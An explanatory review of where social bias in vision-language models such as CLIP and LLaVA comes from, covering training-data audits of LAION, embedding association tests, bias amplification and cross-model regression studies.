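# Where social bias in vision-language models comes from: training data, pretrained components and internal reasoning

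## How vision-language models are built, and what social bias in them means

A large vision-language model (LVLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. People use these models to caption photographs, describe scenes and answer questions about pictures. The models also associate jobs, character traits and crime with a person's apparent gender, race or age when nothing in the picture supports the link. Researchers call this social bias and explain it in three main ways: models learn it from their training data, inherit it from the ready-made parts that developers build them from, or produce it through how they use information while answering. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) lists uneven allocation of resources and unfair representation of social groups among the possible harms.

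A question from *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis* (Ji, Jia and colleagues, 2025) can serve as the running example: "Is the main figure in this picture a nurse?" If a user asks this about a photograph of a woman in a nurse's uniform and then about one of a man in the same uniform, the right answer is yes both times. If the model answers yes for the woman and no for the man, gender may have influenced an answer that should have depended on the uniform. One such pair proves little, because the two photographs also differ in pose, lighting and background. A consistent difference across many photographs is harder to attribute to those other factors.

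### From captions to an image encoder

Many LVLMs use CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021, to process images. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a long list of numbers), and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both networks from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 query terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs per term.

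The model is trained contrastively, meaning that it learns by distinguishing correct image-caption pairs from incorrect ones. Each training step uses a batch of N images and their N captions (N = 32,768). The model computes the cosine similarity of every image vector with every caption vector, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Only N of the N² possible pairs are correct. For each image, the similarities are converted into probabilities over all the captions in the batch, and the penalty is larger when the true caption's probability is lower. The same is done for each caption over all the images, and the two penalties are averaged. Over many batches, this moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart.

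The model learns what "nurse" means from captioned images. If captions containing "nurse" mostly accompany pictures of women, then a woman's face or hair helps the model pick out the right caption, just as a uniform does, and nothing in the training objective discourages it from using those cues. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP models learned many social biases because the image-text pairs were unfiltered and uncurated.

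A trained CLIP model can classify images without further training. The user writes candidate labels, such as "nurse" and "doctor", and CLIP picks the label whose vector lies closest to the image's. It can choose only among those labels and cannot write a sentence.

### From encoder to assistant

To get sentences, developers join an image encoder to a language model. The standard open example is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, assembled from three parts:

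- CLIP's image encoder, which turns the picture into a grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image.
- A connector, at first a single matrix W. It multiplies the image features Z to give H = WZ, a sequence of visual tokens with the same length as the language model's word vectors.
- Vicuna, a language model tuned for conversation from Meta's LLaMA, which processes the visual tokens and the user's words as one sequence and produces the reply one token at a time.

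Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they used 595,000 image-caption pairs to adjust only the connector, so that its output would be usable by a language model that had never processed an image. In the second, called visual instruction tuning, they used 158,000 examples of questions and requests with good answers to adjust the connector and the language model together. They kept the image encoder frozen in both stages, so it retained whatever CLIP had learned about women and nursing, although the connector and language model could learn to use that information differently.

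Vicuna can also introduce bias, because it learned from text which words tend to follow which before it processed any image. This language prior can favour "she" after "nurse" whatever the picture shows. The instruction data can introduce bias too. Liu and colleagues generated them with a text-only version of GPT-4, which received captions of each image and a list of the objects in it with their positions, and wrote conversations as though it could see the scene. In a hypothetical case, GPT-4 could write "she" for a nurse whose gender the caption didn't give, and LLaVA would then train on "she" as the correct answer.

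This design is still in use. LLaVA-1.5, which many bias studies test, uses a CLIP encoder for 336-pixel images and a two-layer network as its connector (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024). *ViCA* (2026) still follows the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, including its 665,000 instruction examples, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) presents LLaVA as a minimal template for building a large vision-language model. Other developers choose different parts; MiniGPT-v2, for instance, joins the EVA encoder to Meta's LLaMA 2 chat model.

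Many developers then add safety training, which rewards a model for harmless answers and for declining certain requests. LLaVA's two training stages include no such step; Liu and colleagues relied on filters for users' text and images when they released it. Safety training may weaken a stereotype, or it may teach the model to avoid stating one that its internal vectors still contain.

### Four things called bias

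Papers on this subject use the word "bias" for at least four different things, and a model can have one without the others.

Unequal accuracy means a model makes more mistakes about one group than another. In the running example, the model recognises female nurses more reliably than male nurses. This kind of bias can exist only when there is a right answer.

Association bias is a link between a social group and a concept that the evidence in the image does not justify. It can appear when a question has no right answer. *ModSCAN* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024), for example, shows a model two cropped faces and asks which is the nurse. Radford and colleagues gave CLIP 10,000 face photographs and a set of labels that included "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP assigned 16.5% of the male faces and 9.8% of the female faces to these crime labels. An association can also appear among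 a model's less probable answers. For photographs of members of the US Congress, CLIP's most probable labels included "lawmaker" and "legislator" for both sexes. When Radford and colleagues lowered the probability threshold to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

Default skew is a model's tendency to favor one answer when the input gives no evidence either way. For example, a model has a male default if it nearly always writes "he" when asked to describe a figure in a surgical gown, cap and mask, photographed from behind. The same model may switch to "she" once the word "nurse" appears in the question, so a male default and a female association with nursing can coexist.

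People often mistake imbalance in a dataset, where one group appears more often than another, for association, where a group is linked to a trait such as an occupation. Suppose a dataset shows 900 men and 100 women, and a tenth of each group are nurses. The dataset is imbalanced, but gender and nursing are not associated in it. Suppose a second dataset shows 500 men and 500 women, with 10 male nurses and 90 female nurses. It is balanced by gender but strongly stereotyped. Adding pictures of women until the totals match would fix the imbalance in the first dataset, but it would not remove the stereotype in the second, where the totals already match.

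A model that links nurses with women has partly learned a fact, since most nurses are women. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, found that the gender associations of 50 occupation words in a language model's vectors correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States. But the running question is about one person, whose uniform, badge and surroundings are better evidence than any national statistic. When the picture is ambiguous, as with a person in scrubs who could be a doctor or a nurse, relying on the statistic may raise average accuracy, but it concentrates the mistakes on male nurses and female doctors.

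### The accuracy gap and the FACET photographs

The simplest measure of unequal accuracy is a subtraction. Ji and colleagues compute a model's accuracy separately for each group and take the largest difference between any two groups:

$$\text{accuracy gap} = \max_{i,j}\,|Acc_i - Acc_j|$$

For gender, they keep the sign of the gap, men minus women, to show its direction. All four LLaVA models they tested answered the nurse question correctly more often for women, by 7 to 16 percentage points. Electrician was among the most biased occupations for three of the four models, and those three answered correctly more often for men. For each input, they picked the prompt at random from ten wordings, such as "Is there a nurse in the image?"

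The photographs came from *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), a dataset used throughout this field. It labels 50,000 people in 32,000 real photographs with one of 52 roles, mostly occupations and pastimes. Trained annotators from six countries also recorded how they perceived each person's gender presentation, age group and skin tone, since a photograph cannot establish how people identify themselves. They perceived 67% of the people as having more stereotypically male attributes and 21% as having more stereotypically female ones. This imbalance does not by itself create an accuracy gap, because the gap compares rates calculated within each group, but it makes the figures for women noisier. If an occupation has only twenty pictures of women, one changed answer moves their accuracy by five percentage points. Taking the largest difference among three or more groups makes this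 noise worse, because it picks out the groups whose accuracy chance has raised or lowered the most.

Gustafson and colleagues measured gaps in recall between people whom annotators perceived as female and male. Recall for nurses, for example, is the share of actual nurses that a model labels as nurses. CLIP's recall was 12.9 points higher for nurses perceived as female, and 16.4 points higher for gardeners perceived as male. Because recall doesn't count false positives, a model that labelled every woman a nurse would have perfect recall for female nurses, so high recall for a group can be a symptom of stereotyping. Not every gap matches a familiar stereotype, since CLIP's recall was also 16 points higher for female reporters. The labels also depend on annotators' judgement. Annotators could label a person in scrubs as both "doctor" and "nurse", and if they chose "doctor" more readily when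 the person was a man, the labels would reflect their own expectations.

### The embedding association test

Researchers look for association bias inside a model by comparing its vectors. Bias measured this way is called intrinsic, as opposed to bias in the model's answers. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues devised the method for words by adapting the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which infers associations from how fast people sort words or pictures into categories. They replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. Steed and Caliskan extended the test to images in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (2020), and others have since applied it to CLIP, where it can include both images and words.

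The test needs two target sets, X and Y, such as pictures of women and of men, and two attribute sets, A and B, such as nursing words and engineering words. For each picture w, the association score s is its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B. The effect size d compares the two groups:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of } s \text{ over } X - \text{mean of } s \text{ over } Y}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over all pictures in } X \text{ and } Y}$$

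Here is a tiny case. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Picture | Average similarity to nursing words | Average similarity to engineering words | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Woman 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Man 1 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Man 2 | 0.22 | 0.23 | −0.01 |

The women's mean score is 0.05 and the men's is 0, a difference of 0.05. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.031, using the sample formula that *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies. So d is 0.05 / 0.031, or about 1.6. The positive sign means the women's pictures lie closer to nursing, relative to engineering, than the men's do.

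By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, and d cannot exceed 2. The value of 1.6 here means that the two groups separate cleanly, but the differences between the model's vectors may still be small. Dividing every score in the table by ten would leave d unchanged, because the standard deviation would shrink along with the difference. The effect size also does not estimate how often a model will deny that a man is a nurse.

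A permutation test then checks whether the result could be due to chance by reshuffling the pictures between X and Y and recomputing the difference. Four pictures can be split between X and Y in only six ways, two in each, so even the most extreme split occurs by chance one time in six, which is too often to count as significant. This is why Steed and Caliskan warn that an insignificant result does not show a lack of bias. They add that a positive result applies only to the pictures tested, unless those pictures represent their categories well. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) similarly says that the word version of the test can confirm a stereotype but cannot prove its absence. However, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that the word version systematically overestimates bias.

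### Three accounts of the origin

The data account holds that a model learns its social bias mainly from the images and captions in its training set. CLIP, for example, would link women with nursing because captions on the internet do. The strongest general statement of this account is in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025), which compared 131 CLIP models and found that the training dataset predicted intrinsic bias better than any other factor examined, while architecture mattered little. If this account is right, changing the data should change the bias.

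The component account starts from how developers assemble LVLMs. Liu and colleagues built LLaVA from a pretrained vision encoder and a pretrained language model, and warned that it could inherit bias from both. *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* (2020) had already investigated how much of the bias in joint image-text embeddings comes from language and how much from vision. A direct way to test this account is to swap one component, keep the rest, and see whether the bias changes with it.

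According to the internal-processing account, bias also lies in which information a model uses to reach an answer. Ji and colleagues argue that LLaVA relies more on gender-revealing regions such as the face when the nurse is a man, and more on clothing and background when the nurse is a woman. Counting captions or listing components would not reveal this difference, so researchers have to look inside the model, or alter part of it while it runs and see how the answer changes.

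### Where a bias is learned and where it acts

These accounts often answer different questions, so more than one can be correct. One may explain where the model learned a bias, while another explains where in the model that bias acts. When a user asks about the nurse, the training data affect the answer only through the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A stereotype learned from captions can therefore influence the answer only through some computation with those weights, and a computation that favours women as nurses must have acquired that tendency somewhere.

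Suppose an experimenter switches off one layer of LLaVA's language model and the nurse gap disappears. This would show that the layer carried the bias or was at least necessary for it. The layer's weights may hold a stereotype from Vicuna's training text, or the layer may simply pass on a signal from CLIP's encoder, which CLIP learned from web captions. The experiment does not distinguish between these origins, and it is not evidence against the view that the bias came from training data. Likewise, a close match between captions and a model's bias does not show which layer turns that bias into a "no".

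The accounts conflict when someone claims that one of them is enough to explain the bias. If two models trained on identical data had very different nurse gaps, the data alone could not explain the difference. Nor could a shared frozen encoder alone explain an equally large difference between two LVLMs.

The wording of a task can change a model's bias even when its training data and weights stay the same. In their experiment with the crime labels, Radford and colleagues also included non-human labels such as "animal" and "gorilla". CLIP assigned a crime-related or non-human label to 35.0% of the pictures of children aged three to nine. When they added the label "child", the figure fell to 4.3%.

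## What the training images and captions contain, and how well they predict a model's bias

If CLIP's bias comes from its training data, CLIP should associate a word more strongly with women the more often captions containing that word accompany pictures of women. Researchers can check this by counting. OpenAI has not released CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs, so they count in LAION-400M, an open dataset of similar size built as a substitute. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, includes models trained on LAION-400M, so anyone can examine both the training data and the resulting models.

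The captions in LAION-400M are alt text, the short descriptions that web pages supply for people who cannot see an image. A filter based on CLIP dropped every image-caption pair whose vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.3. This step could have carried CLIP's biases into the dataset. If CLIP gave images of male nurses a lower similarity to the word "nurse" than images of female nurses, the filter would have removed a larger share of the male nurses.

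The first audits mostly examined text. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) found 34,516 captions containing "Desi", a word for people of South Asian descent, and 34.1% of these entries also had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) ran a hate-speech detector over millions of captions and found nearly 12% more hateful content in LAION-2B than in its smaller predecessor, LAION-400M. Neither audit could measure how often a word like "nurse" accompanies a picture of a woman, because that requires knowing who is in each picture.

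### Labelling 200 million people

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels the people in the 90.7% of the dataset that could still be downloaded. An object detector, YOLO11, first drew a box around each person it found. An annotator checked 200 images and judged 82.5% of them correct; 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5% missed someone. The team then discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably agree with human ones below that size. About 200 million boxes remained, in 107.5 million images.

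To label gender, they first had three vision-language models (InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6) classify a sample of three million boxes as "male", "female", "mixed" or "unclear". They then selected 25,000 boxes per label, nearly all of which the three models had agreed on, and used most of these to train a smaller classifier built on SigLIP, an encoder pair similar to CLIP. The classifier matched 97.2% of the agreed labels it had not trained on, and then labelled all 200 million boxes.

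On the FACET photographs, the classifier matched only 90% of the human gender labels. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to errors in FACET, which would make roughly one in ten of its gender labels unreliable. Several other models disagreed with the annotators at similar rates, and some of the human labels looked wrong when inspected. But models trained on similar web data can also make the same mistakes.

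To label race and ethnicity, the team first collected a million boxes for each of seven categories, from images whose captions contained a matching country name or ethnic term. They kept a box only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested, which happened for 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" and 2.7% of those for "Latino". The second classifier therefore learned from people whose appearance most plainly fits a category, and it matched 87% of the labels produced this way in a held-out set.

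Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. To compare them with the classifier, Girrbach and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance would produce. If two labellers agreed on 70% of images and chance would give 16%, kappa would be 0.54 / 0.84, or about 0.64. For race and ethnicity, kappa averaged 0.638 between a person and the classifier, and was 0.654 between the two people. So the classifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. This is close to the best that any labeller of perceived race could do, but many individual labels are still open to dispute. The annotators often disagreed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who was East Asian or Southeast Asian.

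In this check, the classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when a person was mostly hidden and the annotators had chosen "unclear".

### Who appears, and with which words

Men appear in 42% of the boxes and women in 35%; the rest are mixed or unclear. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that this imbalance explains why CLIP treats men as the default gender. The explanation is plausible, but counting men and women cannot establish it, and they did not test it separately.

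The measured size of the imbalance also depends on which classifier labels the images. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) ran two standard classifiers on the same 79,902 faces from the much larger LAION-5B. FairFace labelled 57 to 61% of the faces male, and DeepFace labelled more than 70% male. The sampling error was about half a percentage point, so the choice of classifier affected the result far more than the choice of images. Both classifiers labelled most of the faces male and 50 to 60% of them White. In LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues' classifier labelled 28% of the boxes White, four times as many as the next group, and left more than half unlabelled for race.

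For the link with crime, Girrbach and colleagues took 63 words such as "thief", "terrorist" and "fraud" and found every image with one of them in its caption. They compared each group's share of these images with its share of the dataset as a whole:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{share among crime-word images} - \text{share in the dataset}}{\text{share in the dataset}}$$

| Group | Change relative to expected share |
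|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

To see what an increase of 206% means, suppose that 2% of the labelled images in the dataset show Middle Eastern people. If crime words were unrelated to ethnicity, 20 of every 1,000 images with such words in their captions would show Middle Eastern people. With the increase, about 61 do, roughly three times as many, and the other 939 show people from other groups. Captions of Middle Eastern people may still rarely mention crime. If one caption in 1,000 contained a crime word overall, about three in 1,000 would do so for this group.

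The count also doesn't show that the person in the picture is the supposed criminal. The list includes "arrest", "prosecution" and "warrant", and a caption with the word "terrorist" might accompany a photograph of a victim, a soldier or a minister. This matters less for CLIP than for a human reader, because contrastive training matches the whole image with the whole caption, so a model can learn to associate a group's appearance with "terrorist" even from pictures that don't show a terrorist.

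The tone of the captions also differs by group. Excluding neutral captions, an automatic sentiment scorer rated 33% of captions as negative for images showing only men, 21% for images showing only women, and 40% for images of Middle Eastern people. However, a hate-speech detector found more hateful captions with pictures of women, many of them pornographic, a difference that sentiment scores alone would have hidden.

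Girrbach and colleagues did not label age, but Dominguez-Catena and colleagues did. Women were over-represented among younger faces and men among older ones, with the crossover at age 30 according to FairFace and 40 according to DeepFace. Faces labelled angry were disproportionately male, and faces labelled happy were disproportionately female. The emotion result is weaker than the age result because the emotion classifier was only 66.4% accurate on its own test set. If it mistook men's neutral faces for angry ones, it would produce the same pattern.

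### From caption counts to CLIP's associations

To connect the data with a model, Girrbach and colleagues needed one number per concept for each. Their main list held 2,261 social roles and occupations, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", each of which appeared in at least 100 captions. For each concept c they gathered the images whose captions contained the word and kept those that showed only women or only men, because a caption for a mixed group often leaves open whom the word describes. The data side is then the female share:

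$$f(c) = \frac{\text{women-only images}}{\text{women-only images} + \text{men-only images}}$$

For the model side they adapted the embedding association test to a single word. They took a set F of pictures of women and a set M of pictures of men, and measured how much closer the word's vector lies to the first set than to the second:

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F}\cos(x,c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{standard deviation of }\cos(w,c)\text{ over all pictures } w}$$

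A positive score means that CLIP associates the word more with women. The team plotted each concept's score against its female share and fitted a straight line to the points. R squared (R²) measures how well the line fits. It is 1 if every point lies on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than always guessing the average score.

Four made-up concepts show how this works. The best line through them is: score = 1.7 × (female share − 0.5).

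| Concept | Female share in the data | CLIP score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Receptionist | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.34 |
| Farmer | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.34 |
| Mechanic | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.68 |

The four scores average 0, and their squared distances from that average add up to 1.68. Their squared distances from the line add up to 0.52, so R² is 1 − 0.52/1.68, or 0.69.

In the real data, R² depended on which pictures of men and women the team used, even with the same model and captions. It was 0.57 with synthetic faces from CausalFace, 0.64 with photographs from the Phase dataset, and 0.71 with pictures from LAION-400M itself. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The fit was worse for a second list of 356 words, which included many adjectives that often describe things other than people.

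Girrbach and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They used prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 usable images per concept, and computed the share that showed women. Each concept's female share in LAION-400M predicted this share with an R² of 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other.

### What "60 to 70% of gender bias" means

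Girrbach and colleagues conclude from these results that co-occurrence in the data linearly predicts 60 to 70% of gender bias in the models. This means that, across words, female share accounts for that much of the variance in the models' scores. The percentage doesn't measure how much of any one stereotype came from the data. In the made-up table, R² is 0.69, but "farmer" scores on the female side even though most of its pictures show men.

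R² also doesn't measure whether a model uniformly exaggerates the bias in its data or adds a default skew towards men. If every CLIP score in the table doubled, the line would be twice as steep, but R² would still be 0.69. R² would also stay the same if every score shifted towards men by the same amount. There are signs of such a skew in the results, since concepts with about as many women as men in the data tended to lean male in CLIP.

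The figure covers perceived binary gender only. Girrbach and colleagues tried the same analysis for race but call the results inconclusive, because too few captions pair the concepts with people who are not White. The 206% figure therefore describes the captions, and this study does not establish that their link between Middle Eastern people and crime predicts the same link in CLIP. Even for gender, the fit was poor for crime words alone. Nearly all of the 59 crime words leaned male in both the data and the model, but how strongly a word leaned in the data was only weakly related to how strongly it leaned in the model. This may be partly because words that all lean the same way leave little variation for a line to explain.

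The figure also applies to vectors and generated images, not to an LVLM's answers, and LLaVA's encoder was trained on OpenAI's unpublished data rather than LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues found a similar mix of people in CC12M, another web dataset, so it is reasonable to expect similar associations in OpenAI's data, although nobody outside the company can confirm this by counting.

### How far the correlation supports the data account

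A CLIP model trained from scratch learns about nurses only from its images and captions, so in a broad sense its associations have to come from that data. It is an open question whether simple counts capture how this happens. Counts from LAION-400M predicted Stable Diffusion's bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's, even though Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B. Similar stereotypes run through much of the web, so counts from one web dataset may predict the bias of a model trained on another. The correlation is therefore good evidence that models absorb stereotypes common in web data, but weaker evidence about the effect of any particular dataset. To measure that effect, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model.

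The labels are another weak point, because they came from models that may themselves be biased. A classifier that labelled too many people male for every concept would have little effect on the fit, which depends on differences between concepts. Errors that follow the stereotype are more serious. If the classifier labels a half-hidden figure female because of a nurse's uniform, it raises the female share for "nurse", and CLIP may associate the word with women through the same cue. The data and the model would then agree partly because the classifier and CLIP share a bias. The human check found no confusion between men and women, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely for people who are clearly visible.

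Classifier errors are a greater danger for race, particularly for small groups. Suppose a dataset shows 1,000 White people and 40 Middle Eastern people, and the classifier correctly labels 37 of the 40 but also labels 2% of the White people as Middle Eastern. Then 20 of the 57 people labelled Middle Eastern are White. Girrbach and colleagues tested their classifier on equal numbers of people from each category, which hardly reveals this problem.

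Some of the remaining 30 to 40% of the variance is probably noise in the labels and in the choice of test pictures, as the range from 0.57 to 0.71 suggests. Girrbach and colleagues also point to indirect co-occurrence, through which a model can learn to associate a word with women even if the word rarely appears beside a picture of one. Suppose "ward" mostly captions photographs of empty hospital corridors but often shares a caption with "nurse", which often accompanies pictures of women. The model may then place "ward" closer to women, although a direct count would find almost nothing to explain it. Girrbach and colleagues leave measuring such chains to future work. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) found a related problem with attempts to remove bias: balancing a dataset often fails to remove the unwanted dependencies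 because it does not selectively cut the links that produce them.

The relationship between counts and bias may also be curved. In CLIP, the words with the most male-dominated pictures had even stronger male associations than a straight line predicts. But Girrbach and colleagues found that fitting curves instead of lines raised R² by only one to three points. They concluded that better measures of the data, such as indirect co-occurrence, are more promising than better curves.

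### When a model exaggerates its data

The last candidate is amplification, in which a model links a group with a label more strongly than its training data do. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) examined this using a simple image-classification task with controllable bias. Amplification varied with the model's capacity, its overconfidence and the amount of training data. It occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class being predicted. This may often be true of occupation, since apparent gender is usually clear from the face and hair, while telling a nurse from a doctor can depend on a badge.

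Measuring amplification in a model trained on captions is harder than it looks. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the percentage of women in Stable Diffusion's training images (T) with the percentage in its generated images (G) for 62 occupations. For each occupation they computed

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

which is positive when the generated images are further from an even split. In their example, 25% of the training images for "engineer" show women, against 10% of the generated ones. A is then 40 − 25, or 15 points. Across all the occupations and four prompts, the average was 12.57 points.

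Most of this amplification came from a difference in wording between the training captions and the test prompts. More than half of the captions mention gender, and they do so more often when the person's gender is unusual for the job. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mention it, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The test prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never do. Among the "engineer" captions with no gender words, only 10% accompany images of women. The generated images have the same share, so the amplification disappears. When Seshadri and colleagues dropped captions with gender words and chose those most similar to the prompts, the average amplification fell to 4.35 points. When they used the training captions as prompts, it was 0.68 points, or 2.05 for the captions without gender words.

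The same mismatch affects Girrbach and colleagues' counts, which include every caption containing the concept. From "female mechanic", a model can learn to associate "female" with women and still associate "mechanic" alone with men. The female share for "mechanic" then understates how strongly the word alone is associated with men, which may account for some of the unexplained variance.

Seshadri and colleagues' low figures are also incomplete because they exclude occupations whose bias changed direction between training and generation. Girrbach and colleagues saw many such reversals, in which a concept with mostly women in the data still produced mostly pictures of men. *Fair Diffusion* (2023), an earlier study of Stable Diffusion, found that bias in the generated images was stronger than in the training data for firefighters, about equal for coaches and weaker for designers.

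Some of the bias in generated images depends on settings the user chooses after training. Stable Diffusion, for example, starts from random noise and removes it in a number of steps that the user sets. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva et al., 2025) trained a generator of this type on handwritten digits, 90% of which had a background colour assigned to that digit. The same model produced digits with their assigned colour less often than in the training images when it used few steps, and more often when it used many. When Stable Diffusion was given the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", increasing the number of steps raised the share of men from 94.9% to 98.7%. LLaVA-1.5 classified the lawyers by gender, and its own gender biases may affect the exact percentages.

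## What happens to bias when the training data change

Girrbach and colleagues found that captions in LAION-400M predict much of the variation in CLIP's gender associations, but that result comes from a single dataset. If bias comes from the training data, a model trained on other images and captions should have different biases. Researchers test this by comparing existing CLIP models, which together were trained on more than twenty datasets, or by training new models and changing only the data. Comparing existing models takes little compute, but those models rarely differ in their data alone. Training new models avoids this problem but takes much more compute.

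### Comparing 131 existing models

Ghate and colleagues ran embedding association tests on 131 CLIP models, nine from OpenAI and the rest from open projects. The models range from 102 million to 5 billion parameters and cover 55 architectures and 26 training datasets. The tests measure associations with valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant something is, rather than with occupations. A race test, for example, measures whether pictures or names of European Americans lie closer to pleasant concepts than those of African Americans do. Other tests compare women with men and young people with old people. As a baseline without social content, the tests also compare flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons.

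Each comparison can use only images, only text, or both, such as pictures of people and pleasant words. That gives 26 tests per model and 3,406 effect sizes in total. Of these, 79% were positive, meaning that the model's association ran in the same direction as one psychologists have documented in people. But the direction could change with the medium, as pleasant concepts were closer to younger people in text and to older people in images.

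To find out which features of a model predict its effect sizes, Ghate and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects regression:

$$d_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(\text{parameters}) + \beta_2\,\text{architecture} + \beta_3\,\text{dataset} + \beta_4\log(\text{dataset size}) + u_{0j} + u_{1j}\log(\text{parameters}) + u_{2j}\log(\text{dataset size}) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is one effect size in group j, and a group is one kind of test in one medium, such as the race tests that use only images. The β terms are fixed effects, which apply to every group. The u terms are random effects, which give each group its own baseline and its own response to model size and dataset size. The groups have separate baselines because the tests with flowers and insects produce average effect sizes above 1, while the social tests produce much smaller ones. The last term, ε, is what the other terms leave unexplained.

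The dataset is a categorical variable, so the regression estimates one coefficient for each family of datasets, relative to a reference. Ghate and colleagues chose CC12M as the reference because they expected it to produce the least bias. CC12M's creators had replaced people's names in the captions with a generic "person" token.

| Dataset family | Coefficient relative to CC12M |
|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 |
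| CommonPool | 0.399 |
| Merged-2B | 0.396 |
| WebLI | 0.387 |
| DataComp | 0.360 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 0.351 |
| LAION | 0.333 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 |

If a model trained on CC12M had an effect size of 0.1 on a race test, the regression would predict about 0.7, a medium to large effect, for an otherwise identical model trained on DFN. All eight coefficients are statistically significant. Architecture, number of parameters and dataset size had no significant effect.

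The finding that data matter most depends heavily on the two extremes. CC12M lies far below the other datasets and DFN well above them, but the remaining seven differ by less than 0.09, so choosing between LAION and DataComp should make almost no difference. The regression probably also overstates statistical significance. It has no term for the individual model, so it treats 26 scores from one model as independent evidence, although a quirk of that model could affect all of them. The tests measure pleasantness, so they cannot show whether changing the dataset would weaken the link between women and nursing.

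### Does filtering for quality increase bias?

DFN stands for "data filtering network", a neural network that scores image-caption pairs so that developers can keep the best ones. Ghate and colleagues concluded from DFN's high coefficient that automated filtering makes social bias worse. A filter could do this if it gave higher scores to pictures that fit a stereotype, or if it dropped pictures of less common groups. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns that its own method could favour popular or hegemonic views, and mixes the data to counteract this.

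But the figure of 0.608 compares DFN with CC12M, not with the same data before filtering. CommonPool and DataComp offer a closer comparison. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes CommonPool as the unfiltered pool and DataComp as a filtered subset of it. DataComp's coefficient is slightly lower than CommonPool's. This isn't a clean before-and-after test either, because Ghate and colleagues count versions of CommonPool among the filtered datasets. Still, the comparison doesn't suggest that every quality filter raises bias.

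The dataset coefficients are also hard to interpret because each one averages over all the tests, including those for harmless associations such as flowers with pleasantness. Ghate and colleagues compared effect sizes with accuracy on VTAB+, a set of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks, and found that more accurate models have stronger associations of this kind. The correlation was 0.44 to 0.69 for flowers and insects and 0.71 to 0.82 for instruments and weapons, depending on the medium. DFN data produce some of the most accurate CLIP models, so part of the 0.608 coefficient may come from models that have learned more reliably that flowers are pleasant and weapons are not.

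For social groups, the correlations were weaker and less consistent. Better models had a stronger preference for European American faces when the test used only images (r = 0.35), but most of the other correlations for race and age were not significant. For gender, the correlation was −0.51 when the test compared pictures of people with words, and −0.27 when it used only text.

Ghate and colleagues scored a preference for women as positive because earlier studies had found that language tends to associate women with more pleasant words than men. The negative correlation therefore means that better models rated men more favourably relative to women. The same correlation could arise if a model became less biased, with its score falling from 0.3 to 0, or if it acquired a preference for men, with its score falling from 0 to −0.3.

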